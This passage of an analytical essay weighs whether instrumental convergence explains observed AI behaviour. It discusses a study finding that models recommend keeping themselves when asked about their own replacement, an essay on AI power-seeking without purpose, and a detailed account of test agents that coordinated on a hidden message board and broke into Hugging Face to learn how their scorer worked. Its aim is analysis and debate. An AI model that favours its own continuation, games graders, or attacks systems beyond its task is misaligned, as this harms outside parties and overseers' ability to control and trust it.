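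The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the old system when it is in the role of that system, but recommends replacing it when it is in the role of the new one. A model can reasonably recommend against switching when the improvement is small, but its recommendation should be the same in both roles. The rate was above 40% for 13 of 23 models, and ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

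A model that answered by coin toss would favour itself in both roles 25% of the time, so a moderate rate needn't mean much by itself. But it would also favour the other system in both roles 25% of the time, and Migliarini and colleagues report that this almost never happens, so the bias is real. It was strongest when the candidate was less than 2 points better, which left more room for argument. Models in the deployed role cited the costs and risks of switching, then dismissed the same costs when they were the candidate.

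The connection to instrumental convergence is less clear here. Suppose the old system scores 80 and the new one 82, and the company wants high scores. An agent with the company's goal should recommend the new system whether it is the old system or the new one, because the new system will do the job better. This is one of Bostrom's exceptions to self-preservation. A model that argues for keeping itself is therefore either pursuing some other goal or not reasoning about means and ends at all.

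Models that reasoned more had lower rates, which supports the same conclusion. The rate was 76.6% for a version of Qwen3-30B that answers directly and 33.2% for a version trained to reason first. Raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to high cut its rate from 69.8% to 37.9%. If models favoured themselves because they had reasoned that survival was useful, more reasoning should hardly weaken the effect. A simpler explanation is that a model argues for whichever side the prompt assigns to it. This also fits the finding that competitive language raised the rate, while describing the successor as a continuation of the same system lowered it.

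A bias of this kind could still matter in practice, whatever its cause. A company that asked its biased AI system whether to replace it would get bad advice.

### Seeking power without a purpose

*Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026), a November essay on the forum LessWrong, considers agents that seek power without a good reason, whereas most arguments about power-seeking assume that the agent has a reason. Training can give a model this tendency in two ways. Reinforcement learning may reward gaining access or control so often that the model keeps doing it when it no longer helps. The model may also take on the character of someone who likes power from the text it was trained on.

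Taylor combines this with the fact that models' abilities are uneven. They can be excellent at tasks with a clear test of success, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether a step helps a larger plan. Such a model could skilfully carry out a dangerous step in a plan that had no realistic chance of working.

Better locks deter Carlsmith's employee, because she compares the theft with keeping her job. A model with a habit of seeking access doesn't make that comparison, so it might try even with a 1% chance of success, and it could do a lot of damage before it failed. Taylor concludes that this danger will arrive earlier than the danger from agents that seek power rationally, and that developers should put more effort into limiting what models can do.

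The office tasks give little support to the idea that such habits are already common. When the shortcut was permitted but useless, models took it only once in 210 runs. The role-swap results fit the idea better, because the models favoured themselves at the expense of the stated objective. Neither experiment involved long projects or much freedom to act, the conditions in which Taylor expects problems.

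### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

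The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a practice program through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30% to 40% of these tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used that way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some, mostly those with impossible tasks, found a way to leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

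The agents had already found another way to work out the correct flags. They didn't submit them because they believed the test's scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw. So they hoped to learn how the scorer worked from private files at Hugging Face. But OpenAI hadn't included that check, and an agent could have passed by submitting its flag.

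### What the agents seemed to want

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label the reasons each agent gave, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
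| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason for about 60% of them was to understand the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or records. These figures are rough because Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the labelling, had itself taken part in the attack.

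Many agents joined the break-in without a clear idea of how it would help, hoping to find something interesting to share. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, because information and access are useful for many purposes, and an agent can want them before it knows what it will use them for. The same behavior could also come from a habit of exploring.

The agents' willingness to help each other is harder to reconcile with the usual account of instrumental convergence. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, sometimes under pressure from other agents. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

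An agent that cares only about its own score would rarely volunteer. Suppose it has a 2% chance of passing, and volunteering for an experiment would reduce this to zero while raising the chances of 100 other agents by 1 percentage point each. Volunteering loses it 0.02 expected passes if it values only its own, but gains 0.98 if it values every agent's equally. Many volunteers believed the scorer would reject them anyway, so they had little to lose. Bostrom's exception for programs with many copies may also apply.

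### Which explanation fits

Unclear instructions explain very little of the decision to attack. The prompt limited each agent to one flaw, and agents often wrote that they were acting outside their task. One wrote that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. However, agents also received assignments on the message board and may have treated them as orders.

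There is good evidence that many agents treated the attack as a means to an end, since nearly all of them wanted something that would help with scoring. The agent that had organised much of the earlier cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, and seems to have lost interest when other agents found no sign of it. Another agent dropped a risky experiment on the scorer after estimating that it had a less than 5% chance of helping and a more than 20% chance of ruining the agent's own task. Agents with impossible tasks were also in much the same position as those in the blocked variant of *Instrumental Choices*, where forbidden shortcuts were about nine times as common as in the baseline.

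Training habits probably contributed too. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and a researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. An agent might have learned to treat anything between it and a good score as a problem to solve, which would produce most of the same actions as careful planning. The attack also shows some of the unevenness Taylor describes, because the hacking was skilled but the plan rested on a false belief about the scorer.

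Imitation is the hardest explanation to assess. Agents greeted the message board with great excitement and talked of sacrifice and the collective, which sounds like fiction. But they began with a dry technical task that didn't call for role-play, so stories may have influenced only their language and not their decisions.

OpenAI could help separate these explanations by rerunning the test and truthfully telling the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If the original attack on Hugging Face was a means to a passing score, nearly all the agents should now submit the flag they already have and leave Hugging Face alone. If many still went looking for credentials and private files, habit would be the better explanation.

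One agent refused to join the attack because it was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher because that would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part. Across all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but very rarely about hiding from people, which an agent planning to take power from people would presumably have to do.

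### Confirmation or coincidence

Some writers saw the break-in as confirming what they had long expected. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) describes the findings as "exactly what has been predicted" and lists instrumental convergence as a clear secondary motive, saying that agents sought general knowledge and capability for themselves and the group. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), an essay marking a year since the book of the same name, describes swarms that acquired resources and investigated "their own mortality".

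That last phrase shows how much a description can add to the facts. The closest match in the account by Wijk and colleagues is a project to find out why the agents' computing environments kept crashing and restarting. The agents were interested largely because a restart might have replaced a practice program with an easier one. Wanting to know about restarts in order to cheat on a test is different from worrying about death.

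Other critics object to this kind of language in general. In *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) attacks a popular retelling that described the groups of agents as secret civilisations. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who accepts that the agents did "unexpectedly bad things" but finds the retelling dangerously misleading. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that people in the AI industry read intentions into whatever models do.

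The critics are right to warn about tone, but they overestimate what the instrumental explanation assumes. It requires only that an agent's choices depend on their likely results. Researchers can test this by comparing how often an agent takes a useful shortcut with how often it takes a useless one, without assuming anything about feelings or consciousness.

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, a LessWrong essay from October, Arepo (2026) makes the more basic objection that people have used the term so loosely that it may never have amounted to a real prediction. Arepo doubts that anyone can fix the definition, and argues that even on the most charitable reading, the idea predicts AI behaviour much less well than a good general theory should. Arepo also groups it with other sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence, few of which came true, and criticises people who cite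 the Hugging Face attack as support for it. Arepo calls for a better-grounded framework and warns that scenarios built on the idea may do harm by encouraging warlike and nationalistic attitudes.

The charge of incoherence is too strong. Turner's team and Tarsney give exact definitions and prove theorems with them, and nobody has shown that the definitions contradict themselves. Arepo's objection about prediction is stronger. The exact versions are little help in predicting what a particular system will do until someone specifies its likely goals, and the loose versions can fit almost anything an AI does that looks like gaining an advantage.

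The break-in is weak evidence for the general thesis for a related reason. Suppose you think two explanations of these agents' behavior are equally likely: they seek influence because it serves most goals, or training taught them to pass tests by any means. If an event like this had a 60% chance under the first explanation and a 50% chance under the second, it should raise your confidence in the first from 50% to only about 55%.

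Hundreds of agents with different tasks ended up pursuing information about the scorer, credentials and shared infrastructure. This convergence is some evidence for the thesis, but the agents had nearly the same final goal, because all the tasks came from one test and the agents thought the same scorer would judge them all. The evidence would be much stronger if agents with quite different goals, such as writing a history, running a shop and proving a theorem, all went after the same credentials.
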